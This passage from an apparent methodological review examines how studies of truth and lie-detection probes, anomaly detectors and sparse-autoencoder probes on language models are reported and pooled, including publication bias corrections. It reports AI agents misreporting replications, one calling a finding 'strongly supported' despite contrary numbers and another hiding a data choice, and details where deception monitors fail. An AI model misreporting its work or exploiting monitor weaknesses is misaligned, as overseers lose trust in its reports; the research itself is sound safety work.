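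Johnston and colleagues also scored each detector separately on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and on questions where their answers differ. If the detectors were responding to Bob's wrong answers, they should do better where the answers differ. In 19 of the 22 combinations of model and method, they did worse there. The detectors may mostly be picking up the context, such as the kind of name in the prompt, although a model could also apply Bob's rule internally on questions where that rule gives the right answer.

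The paper's remaining candidate explanation is linear separation, measured as the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, though SciQ was a notable exception. But the ratio describes the failure more than it explains it, because a detector that measures distance from Alice's activations will struggle when Bob's lie in the same place. Calculating the ratio also requires labelled examples of Bob's behaviour, which a developer facing an unknown anomaly would not have.

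The data rule out some simple explanations. Label shift can't fully explain the low scores, because Sentiment, NLI and Hemisphere scored low on Llama without it, and Population scored 0.91 on Mistral with it. Sentiment and Population also show that a yes-or-no variable for whether the model learned the quirk isn't enough. The data can't separate the effect of arithmetic from the effects of other features the five datasets share, or a difference between the two models from chance in a particular finetuning run. Testing the detectors on checkpoints saved while finetuning a model on one dataset would isolate the effect of the quirk's strength.

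### Does truth have one direction?

A larger dispute about moderators concerns truth probes. If a model represented truth in the same way on every task, a probe trained on one task should work on the others. Three recent papers tested this and came to different conclusions.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model marked the answers, and the team trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether each answer was correct. Probes transferred well among three datasets of factual recall but mostly failed elsewhere. The probes' weight vectors usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular),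 and this similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with success at transfer. Probes trained on six datasets scored much lower on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. A more complex classifier, which routed each input to one of 16 small networks, did no better.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a more positive result for Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs around 0.55. In the sycophantic cases, the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the inverted cases, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe trained on the inverted labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth.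 Reversing its output would give 0.72, so part of this failure comes from how the label was defined. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

The paper takes the success of joint training as evidence that a general truth direction exists, even though probes trained on a single domain often fail to find it. But joint training includes examples from the test domain, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, one probe could add up several separate directions, one per domain. Azizian and colleagues' probe trained on all seven datasets scored only slightly below the seven specialised probes, and about the same as a probe made by summing their weights. They read this as evidence of separate directions, so the two papers interpret similar joint-training results in opposite ways. For detecting a new kind of lie, the relevant test leaves that kind out of training, and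 the results there are much worse.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also offers an apparently excellent moderator. It compares the weight vectors a and b of two probes with a modified cosine,

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure explains 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The reason is fairly simple. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe that agrees with it will also score well. The measure is a useful check on the geometry, but it requires a good probe for the new domain, and a developer who had one would not need to transfer another.

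Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied the layer, the prompt and the difficulty of the task in one study. They built six datasets of statements about cities and three about sums, and probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, the same probe had an AUROC near 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. By the middle layers, it worked on both kinds of statement. The early probe had probably learned which words go together, and in a negated statement that association makes the statement false.

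Difficulty also affected the results. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Statement length could account for part of this gap. Asking the model whether a simple factual statement was correct produced a truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one produced by just showing it the statement. Asking also improved transfer from two-step sums to facts, to an average AUROC of 0.96.

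Poulis and colleagues point out that some papers on this question probe whether a statement in the input is true, as theirs does, while others, including one by Azizian and colleagues, probe whether the model's own output is correct. A model's activations can encode that a sum in the prompt is wrong without encoding that the model's own answer to a hard problem is wrong. The papers also differ in model size, layer and subject at the same time, so a regression across three papers cannot separate the effects of these differences. Comparisons within a paper, where only the layer or only the prompt changes, are much better evidence for a moderator.

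### Moderators in research on deception

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions perform close to chance on most of these datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. In the hardest dataset, models are asked whether they know the answer to a hazardous question, and a reply counts as a lie if the model denies knowing an answer it has elsewhere shown it knows.

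Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layers 20 and 40 of Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on this dataset. The AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, the middle of the network. Layer looks like a very large moderator here, but wording also matters. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, while most honest replies do not. Checking only for such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any activations. Among replies that consist entirely of the sentence "I do not know the answer", the layer-40 probe scored 0.779, only a little better than 0.733, the upper end of the range containing 95% of the scores from random directions.

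Using a different layer does not always help. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compares the AUROCs of its logistic probe at two depths in Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on four of the benchmark's datasets.

| What the model lies about | 20% of the way through | 66% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| A property such as being human, in a persuasion game | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
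| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The average change is −0.03. A meta-regression with a single term for depth would therefore estimate little effect of depth, although depth changes two of the four results by 0.16 or more, in opposite directions. An interaction between depth and dataset would capture this, but estimating one takes far more data than most pools will have.

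*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* is the most systematic search for moderators so far. It compares 2,000 probes trained on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, sets of facts, layers and choices of tokens. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among these factors, attributed 70.6% to the instruction pair, 2.7% to the layer, 2.5% to the facts and 0.6% to the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0% and the layer for 5.8%.

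These shares apply only to the options tested. The Gemma probes used layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, which leaves out the early layers where other papers found reversals. The scores also came from small samples of three datasets, so the shares describe differences between probes, not between tasks. Across the ten full evaluation datasets, one standard probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984.

The same paper tests whether probes do better when their training instructions match the kind of deception being detected. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but this figure is too optimistic because the choice used the test results. A single probe chosen on separate examples reached 0.721. A fairer test used 16 artificial datasets, each with a known type of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three on eight datasets, compared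 with about three expected by chance, and beat the standard probe on twelve. Matching seems to help, but less than the 0.797 suggests.

Cooney and colleagues made the largest comparison of how model features relate to results, testing four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Anomaly detection showed the opposite pattern in the two quirky models, working worse on the more capable one, but 31 models are much stronger evidence than two. Something other than capability could still explain the correlations, since more capable models also tend to be newer and larger.

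How the model came to lie had a bigger effect. On models trained to lie, AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" and from 0.93 to 0.62 for a classifier based on unrelated follow-up questions. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour by prompting instead of training, the follow-up classifier still did poorly, so the behaviour itself seems to be a problem for it. The "did you lie?" probe kept an AUROC of 0.90 or more, which suggests that training caused its decline and that the same moderator can matter for one detector but not another.

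*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports related evidence that probe results can differ between a base model and the chat model trained from it. Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. For Llama 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

### A short list of moderators

The features below have at least some evidence behind them, and a coder could usually find them in a paper.

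| Moderator | What to record | Fixed before testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the label | Truth of an input, correctness of an output, or lying | Yes |
| Origin of the false answers | Honest error, prompt or finetuning, and a measure of whether the model learned the behaviour | Yes, if measured without the detector |
| Distance between training and test data | Same dataset, new topic, or new kind of falsehood | Yes |
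| Task | Subject, and number of steps needed to check an answer | Yes |
| Model | Family, capability, and base or chat version | Yes |
| Wording | AUROC of a classifier that sees only the text | Yes, if fitted without the probe's results |
| Layer and training prompt | The choice made, and the data used to make it | Only if the test scores played no part |

With 10 or 20 datasets, an analyst can properly test only one or two of these. The origin of the false answers and the distance between training and test data seem the best candidates, because both have large effects within single papers and matter for deployment. The drop that David and colleagues found when they held out whole datasets also supports testing distance. The rest can go into analyses labelled as exploratory. Disagreements over what counts as deception also affect how the label is coded, so two people should code it independently.

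Layers and prompts need special care because researchers often pick them after seeing results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses layer 33 because transfer among the five truth types was good there, so those transfer scores are probably a little too high. Al Zami and colleagues fixed the middle layer in advance and marked other layers as chosen afterwards. This mattered for Qwen 2.5 72B, where one of their detectors was near chance at the middle layer but reached 0.852 at a deeper layer that they found only by checking other layers. If a coder took the best layer from each paper, this kind of search would look like an effect of depth.

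A moderator that researchers notice only after seeing the results may still be right, and they can test it with a new experiment. The detector that failed on Qwen used the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. Al Zami and colleagues noticed that Qwen stayed fully in character in only 28% of its replies, compared with 68% to 96% for the three models on which the detector worked better. Poor role-play was an obvious explanation, and a meta-regression on only four models could not have ruled it out. After the team rewrote the prompts, Qwen stayed fully in character in 69% of its replies, about the same as Llama. The detector's average AUROC in transfer tests rose only from 0.453 to 0.469, still well below the 0.559 of ordinary probes.

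## How selective reporting distorts interpretability results

A meta-analysis can only pool the results that researchers report. If good results are more likely to be reported than bad ones, the pooled average will be too high, and adding more papers won't correct it. Good results can become overrepresented in at least five ways.

| Route | What it distorts | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Failures stay unpublished | Average effect and lower prediction limit; τ | Up; usually down |
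| Researchers choose the layer, seed, prompt or metric after seeing scores | Each reported score; its standard error | Up; down |
| Researchers drop datasets with low scores | Average effect; τ | Up; usually down |
| The baseline is weak | Gain over the baseline, but not the AUROC itself | Up |
| Early results keep attracting citations after later work qualifies them | Readers' expectations, and the pool if the search follows citations | Up |

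### Unpublished failures

Suppose a probe has an average AUROC of 0.80 across tasks, with a τ of 1.0 on the logit scale. Its true AUROC is then below 0.70 on about 30% of tasks. If researchers never publish those results, the published ones have an average of 0.87 and a τ of 0.70. With many results, the 95% prediction interval would run from 0.62 to 0.96 instead of from 0.36 to 0.97. Omitting the low results raises the average by 0.07 and the lower limit by 0.26, so it distorts predictions for a new task much more than it distorts the average.

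Two posts from Google DeepMind provide direct evidence that some negative results in interpretability never become papers. In a progress update, the company's interpretability team included replications and negative results among work that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later posted negative results online because they did not think them a good fit for a paper. A meta-analyst who searched only for papers would miss both posts, and failures that nobody wrote up are harder still to find.

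No one seems to have counted the negative results that go unpublished. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, state that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but they give no figure. They list some attempts to change this. A challenge to reproduce published machine learning papers has run since 2018, and NeurIPS, a leading conference, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. Another NeurIPS workshop ran a contest for debunking common beliefs about deep learning. The reproducibility challenge and the preregistration workshops drew few submissions compared with the main conferences.

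Better figures come from other fields. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments that all went through one programme, so the full list of experiments was known. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and 40 points more likely to publish them. No comparable list exists for probes, so the argument that unpublished failures inflate published probe results rests largely on analogy. The bias probably has the same direction as in social science, but its size could be quite different. Training a probe takes little compute, so researchers may abandon more attempts without telling anyone. But machine learning papers also tend to print long tables that include methods that did badly.

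Statistical checks can detect only some of the effects of selective reporting. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which analyses how design choices affect language models' performance, notes that model variants nobody trained or reported can't be observed. Its check for publication bias covers only reported results, among which noisy estimates are more likely to look large.

### Choosing the best detector or layer

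A paper that reports only the best score on each dataset can give a distorted picture, even if it includes every dataset. Johnston and colleagues avoid this by publishing both the average AUROC of their anomaly detectors and the AUROC of the best one for ten datasets. The gap between the two shows how large the distortion could be in papers that report only the best score.

| Mean AUROC over the datasets | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
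|---|---|---|
| Average of the detectors | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| One detector throughout, the best on average | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Best detector for each dataset | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The middle row covers only detectors trained on trusted data alone. A paper that reported only the last row would raise the average by 0.13 for Mistral and 0.09 for Llama. It would also make Mistral's results look more consistent, because the standard deviation across datasets falls from 0.17 to 0.12. The lower limit of the prediction interval, calculated on raw AUROCs, would rise from 0.40 to 0.63.

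Much of the gap is real because some detectors suit some datasets better. But a developer with a new task doesn't know which detector will suit it. The last row shows what they could achieve with hindsight, and the first row shows what they could expect from a detector picked at random. The middle row is closest to what a developer would actually do, though it is a little optimistic because the same scores determined which detector was best.

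For Llama, the figures in the first and last rows match scores that combine all the layers, so the gap between them comes only from the choice of detector. Choosing a layer as well could widen the gap. On the Hemisphere dataset, where Llama had not learned the quirk, the detector that applies the Mahalanobis distance to activations scored 0.517 with all layers combined and 0.616 at layer 10. The layer 10 score is higher than the best combined score, 0.583, among detectors that learned only from trusted data.

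Luck can also make the best score too high. If several options are equally good, the best of them will on average exceed the true value by about

c × s × √(1 − ρ),

where s is the standard error of each score and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The constant c depends on the number of options. It is about 1.5 for ten options and 2.1 for 32, the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B. The next table applies this to a useless probe, with a true AUROC of 0.50 at every layer.

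| Test examples per class | Expected best of 32 layers, independent errors | Expected best of 32 layers, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Luck inflates the estimates from small studies most, a pattern funnel plots are meant to reveal. The usual standard error is also too small, because it doesn't account for the search that produced the reported result.

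The same applies to seeds and prompts. In the earlier example of five runs with an average AUROC of 0.80, reporting only the best run would give 0.84. Choosing a metric after seeing the results can change which method scores higher, as it did with the two ways of averaging the performance gap recovered. These choices are not a problem when researchers make them on separate validation data.

### Dropped datasets

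Leaving out a dataset with a low score raises the average and usually makes the results look more consistent. Llama's average rises from 0.71 to 0.80 without the three datasets on which it failed to learn the quirk. That exclusion is defensible because the reason for it is unrelated to the detectors' scores. But a less careful team could check for failed finetuning only on the datasets where its detector scored badly. If its paper didn't mention the excluded datasets, readers couldn't tell that it had done this.

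The choice of metric can unintentionally exclude datasets. David and colleagues could not calculate AUROC for 22 datasets because each contained only one class. These datasets include the harmless conversations that their probes almost always flagged as malicious, so pooling AUROCs would leave out the probes' worst failure.

### A test on 113 datasets

Weak baselines are a particular concern in research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break activations down into many features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on these features than on raw activations. They expected the features to help most when the training data were poor.

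They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. The test sets had 1,945 examples on average. They ran most experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

To build an SAE probe, they converted the activations at the last token of each text to SAE features. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines applied five methods to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each method had ten settings, and the team chose among them without using the test data.

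| Condition | What the team varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Slight loss when added to the baselines |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels corrupted | No gain over logistic regression |
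| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with changes such as a new language | Often worse than logistic regression |

One feature shows why the probes had trouble with shifted data. It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

For the first three conditions, the team used a test they call the "quiver of arrows", which simulates someone choosing whichever of several methods does best on validation data. They recorded the chosen method's test AUROC, then added SAE probes to the available methods and chose again by the same rule. The gain from SAE probes is the second test AUROC minus the first.

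Suppose the best baseline has an AUROC of 0.86 on the validation data and 0.85 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.87 and 0.83. Choosing by validation score would select the SAE probe and lower the test AUROC by 0.02. If researchers chose by test score instead, adding a method could never lower the reported result, so even a useless method would look harmless. Under standard conditions, choosing by validation score selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly.

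This test requires validation data that resemble the test data. That isn't the case for label noise and shifted data, so there the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The test may also be a little unfair to SAEs, because with several SAE probes included, one is more likely to score best on the validation data by luck. But when the team directly compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline, the baseline still did better. The team also used some test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of features, which would have favoured the SAE probes if it had any effect.

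These gains measure how much someone benefits from having the extra method available, so a meta-analyst should not pool them with ordinary differences between two probes. Because the gain is exactly zero on the 99 datasets where the choice did not change, the average gain can be small even when the two kinds of probe are not about equally good.

### How a better baseline changed the result

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same method on 60 datasets that they describe as randomly chosen.

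| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | Share of datasets where the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

In the second row, the SAE probe had access to the whole text but the baseline did not. The third row adds a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, and more than half of the SAE probe's wins disappear. With 60 or fewer datasets, these percentages are possible only if the SAE probe won on 1, 9 and 4 of 46 datasets, so 14 of the 60 were apparently not included. The counts are small, but a paper that stopped at the second row could have reported a promising result.

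In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's first authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Their account is more persuasive because they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. It also suggests that teams who stop looking for baselines sooner will tend to publish overstated gains.

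Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs failed to help on a practical task. Researchers may have left other failures unpublished, or they may have run few such tests. Kantamneni and colleagues presented their own negative results at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, so a thorough negative result can get published.

### Later evidence on sparse autoencoders

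In their post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to practical monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect even on the new data. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did well on data like the training data but clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

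*SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared SAEs with logistic regression probes on artificial data, where the true features are known. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while the probes reached 0.97 (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are correct with the share of true examples found). Mislabelled examples or flaws in language-model datasets can't explain this gap.

Other work suggests that some of the negative results understated how well SAEs work. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering a model's output towards a given topic, found that simple baselines outperform SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled posts from online forums to decide which feature represents each topic. They also set the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all of them. With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a lightweight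 form of finetuning, although prompting still worked better.

Jørgensen and Hansen held out one of their two layers and several forums when tuning their method, which guards against selection. But they gave SAEs labelled data and individual tuning while keeping the published score for LoRA, so the extra effort could explain part of the improvement. A method may score higher in papers that propose it than in papers that use it as a baseline, because researchers usually spend more time on their own method. A meta-analyst can record which role the method played in each paper and test whether scores differ by role.

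*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), compares the results of Kantamneni and colleagues with an earlier paper that found that SAE classifiers outperformed baselines that read only the last token. The weaker baseline could explain the disagreement, but the two papers also differ in other ways. Separating these effects would require matching the models, data, features and classifiers.

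The review also discusses a benchmark of how well interventions control a model's output language. A simple difference-in-means method scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features, but the selected versions used different layers (20 and 25), so the gap can't be attributed to SAEs alone.

### Early claims and replication

Citations can affect which results an analyst finds, though they don't bias a pool that includes every relevant result. Chauhan notes that retracted papers often continue to receive favourable citations. Another example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. A large multi-lab replication found little support for the effect, but someone who read only the earlier papers would find a long, consistent series of positive results.

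These examples are from other fields, but in interpretability the Apollo probe's original detection rate could mislead in the same way, because Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the code. Kantamneni and Engels also published a more favourable post about SAE probes a few months before their negative paper. An analyst who included both would count some of the same work twice, and one who found only the post would reach the wrong conclusion.

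Replication can correct early claims, but few people have replicated interpretability research systematically. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten by people and twenty by AI agents, by running their code. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. Many of these failures involved missing software packages or code that would not run, so the result doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. The standard was also strict, because a project had to pass a check in all three runs.

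Some problems were more serious. One human-written project lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper. In another project, an AI agent replicating published work calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. The result looked worse as a result of that choice, at 0.66 instead of 0.72, so undisclosed choices don't always favour the researcher.

In a third case, an AI agent tried to replicate a well-known finding about how a small set of components in a language model identifies who receives something in a sentence. On their own, the components retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, where full success would be 100%. The agent nevertheless concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the original finding. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the published conclusion during training. If so, a meta-analysis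 that treated the report as an independent replication would count the original claim twice.

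## Testing and correcting for small-study effects

Nobody can count the failed probes that researchers never wrote up, but selective publication may leave a pattern in the published results. In medicine, researchers usually publish a large trial whatever the outcome, while a small trial with a dull result may go unpublished. The published small trials then show larger effects than the large ones. Statisticians call this pattern a small-study effect, whatever its cause, and most checks for publication bias test for it.

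### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

A funnel plot shows each result as a point, with effect size on the horizontal axis and standard error on the vertical axis, usually with zero at the top. Precise results cluster near the average, and imprecise ones spread out below them, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, the lower left corner of the funnel is empty.

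Judging funnel plot asymmetry by eye is unreliable. The simulations in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots* often produced lopsided plots by chance. With ten or fewer studies, even the highest possible value of one asymmetry measure was not enough to rule out chance.

Egger's regression replaces the eye with a fitted line,

yᵢ = a + b·sᵢ + error,

where yᵢ is the effect size, sᵢ is its standard error and each result has weight 1/sᵢ². A slope b clearly different from zero indicates asymmetry, and selective publication of high scores should make b positive. The test often misses real bias when there are few results, so van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen (2019), in *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine*, recommend it only for ten or more.

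A significant slope can have other causes. Small trials may be lower in quality or recruit sicker patients who benefit more from the treatment. Schwab, Kreiliger and Held (2021), in *Assessing treatment effects and publication bias across different specialties in medicine*, tested 5,534 Cochrane meta-analyses and found small-study effects in 19% of them. They then checked whether at least half of the smallest studies were statistically significant, as expected if researchers had withheld null results. Only 3.9% of the meta-analyses showed both signs. They had excluded meta-analyses with an I² of 50% or more because heterogeneity can distort the test, and the same rule would exclude most pools of probe results.

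### Correcting the average

Trim-and-fill is the most popular correction. The analyst removes the most extreme results from the crowded side of the funnel, recalculates the centre, and repeats this until the plot is symmetrical. The analyst then restores the removed results, adds an invented mirror image of each one on the other side, and calculates the corrected average from all the results, real and invented. Van Aert and colleagues advise against the method because it often adds studies when none are missing and doesn't work when true effects vary.

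Trim-and-fill can also disagree with Egger's regression on the same data. *AI Models for Predicting Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) and Post-AKI Mortality* pooled 188 AUROCs and found significant asymmetry (p = 0.005), but trim-and-fill added no studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same two results.

PET-PEESE extends Egger's line to a standard error of zero, where the intercept a is the effect expected from an infinitely large study. This estimate, called PET, is biased when there is a real effect, so if a differs significantly from zero, the analyst fits a second line (PEESE) with sᵢ² in place of sᵢ. For probes, no effect has to mean chance performance, which is 0 on the logit scale but 0.5 in raw AUROC. According to van Aert and colleagues, the method becomes biased when there are fewer than ten results, when true effects vary widely,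 or when the studies are similar in size. A typical pool of probe results could have all three problems.

Selection models describe the publication process directly. They assume that the chance of seeing result yᵢ in print is proportional to

w(pᵢ) × f(yᵢ),

where f is the normal distribution from the random-effects model and w is the relative chance that researchers publish a result with p-value pᵢ. The analyst estimates w together with μ and τ. If researchers publish nonsignificant results a quarter as often as significant ones, each nonsignificant result in print stands for roughly four. These models allow for heterogeneity, but they may need more than 100 results to give stable estimates, and they depend on choosing the right form for w.

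Choosing w is awkward for probes. With 500 test examples per class, an AUROC of 0.54 is already significantly above chance. A researcher who hoped for 0.90 and got 0.60 might well abandon the project despite the tiny p-value. Publication probably depends more on whether a probe beats a baseline or an earlier paper, and a p-value against chance contains almost no information about that.

Loconte and colleagues did not test their pool of human lie-detection results for publication bias because, they said, the papers rarely gave p-values. However, Egger's regression needs only standard errors, which one can calculate from an accuracy and a sample size. The team did include preprints and record every classifier in each paper instead of only the best one, which probably did more to protect their average from bias than a test would have.

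An analyst can average over many corrections instead of choosing one. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) fits 36 models, with or without an average effect, with or without heterogeneity, and under nine assumptions about bias: none, six selection models, PET and PEESE. Models that predict the data better get more weight. In an example from *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026), experiments on precognition gave overwhelming evidence for the effect before this adjustment and almost none after it. Averaging protects against choosing the wrong one of the nine assumptions, but it doesn't help if publication depends on something none of them includes, such as beating a baseline.

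Heterogeneity is the hardest problem for all of these methods. Van Aert and colleagues divided published meta-analyses into subsets so that they could apply several of the methods only where true effects were similar. Only 3.8% of the subsets from a leading psychology journal qualified. The qualifying subsets from psychology and medicine had a median of six results, too few for the methods to work well.

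Ropovik, Adamkovic and Greger (2021), in *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research*, recommend attempting a correction by default, even when a test finds no bias, because the test may be too weak to detect it. They add that no widely used method can handle both selective publication of results and selective choice of the analyses behind them. For probes, selective choice of analyses could easily be the larger problem.

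### The size of corrections in other fields

In *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses*, the largest survey of such corrections, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2024) applied RoBMA to more than 68,000 meta-analyses. They measured effects as d, the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation.

| Field | Meta-analyses | Median d before correction | Median d after correction |
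|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67,386 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Environmental sciences | 199 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Psychology | 605 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Economics | 327 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

In psychology, the median probability that an effect existed fell from 98.9% to 55.7% after correction. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a d of 0.37 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60, and a d of 0.26 to an AUROC of 0.57. Most probe results are much further from chance, so the same correction may not apply to them.

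Bartoš and colleagues point out that real differences between studies can produce the same patterns as bias, but they argue that bias is the more likely explanation when the patterns recur across so many meta-analyses. Their analysis treats all estimates as independent, even when several come from the same study, which can overstate the evidence.

### What counts as a small study of a probe

A trial with 5,000 patients costs far more than one with 50, so a trial's size is a reasonable guide to how much the researchers want to publish it. Test-set size is a much worse guide for probes, because extra questions are often easy to generate. A student's weekend project on one dataset could therefore appear at the top of the funnel plot, among the results that the method treats as most reliable.

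Some test sets are small because good examples are hard to make. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) omits detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for datasets with fewer than 100 negative examples, where a single false positive would exceed that rate. If handmade deception scenarios are both fewer and harder than generated questions, small test sets will have lower scores even without publication bias. This could hide a real publication bias that raises scores on small test sets.

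A shortage of training examples makes the probe worse and so lowers its true AUROC, whereas publication bias makes small studies look better.

The number of datasets is probably a better measure of size. Suppose that a probe's true AUROC averages 0.70 over datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that test sets are large enough to ignore sampling error. If teams publish only when their paper's average is above 0.70, published papers with one dataset will average 0.78, those with four will average 0.74 and those with sixteen 0.72. A funnel plot of single results against test-set size would not show this pattern, but a plot of each paper's average against 1/√m would, where m is the paper's number of datasets or models. This requires many papers on the same question and fairly independent datasets within each paper.

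### A false alarm from the standard error

Even where test-set size is the right measure of study size, the standard error is a poor substitute because it also depends on the AUROC. With 500 examples per class, raising the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95 halves the standard error on the raw scale but increases it by about 70% on the logit scale. Studies with high AUROCs therefore appear larger than they are on the raw scale and smaller on the logit scale.

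In this example, five tasks have AUROCs of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, each measured on 500 examples per class. The studies are all the same size and none is missing. The table shows the results of Egger's regression on each scale.

| Scale | Slope | p-value | AUROC at a standard error of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw AUROC | −28 | 0.005 | 1.16 |
| Logit | 35 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Both slopes are significant and have opposite signs, but they arise only because some tasks are easier than others. On the logit scale, the pattern looks like strong publication bias, and extending the line as PET does would give an estimate far below chance from five scores of 0.60 or more. On the raw scale, the same step gives an impossible value.

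Medical researchers have seen this artefact with other effect sizes. In *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments*, Zwetsloot, Van Der Naald and colleagues (2017) simulated meta-analyses of 300 small animal experiments with a real effect and no publication bias. When they used the standardized mean difference as the effect size, Egger's test indicated asymmetry in every simulation, again because the standard error grows with the effect.

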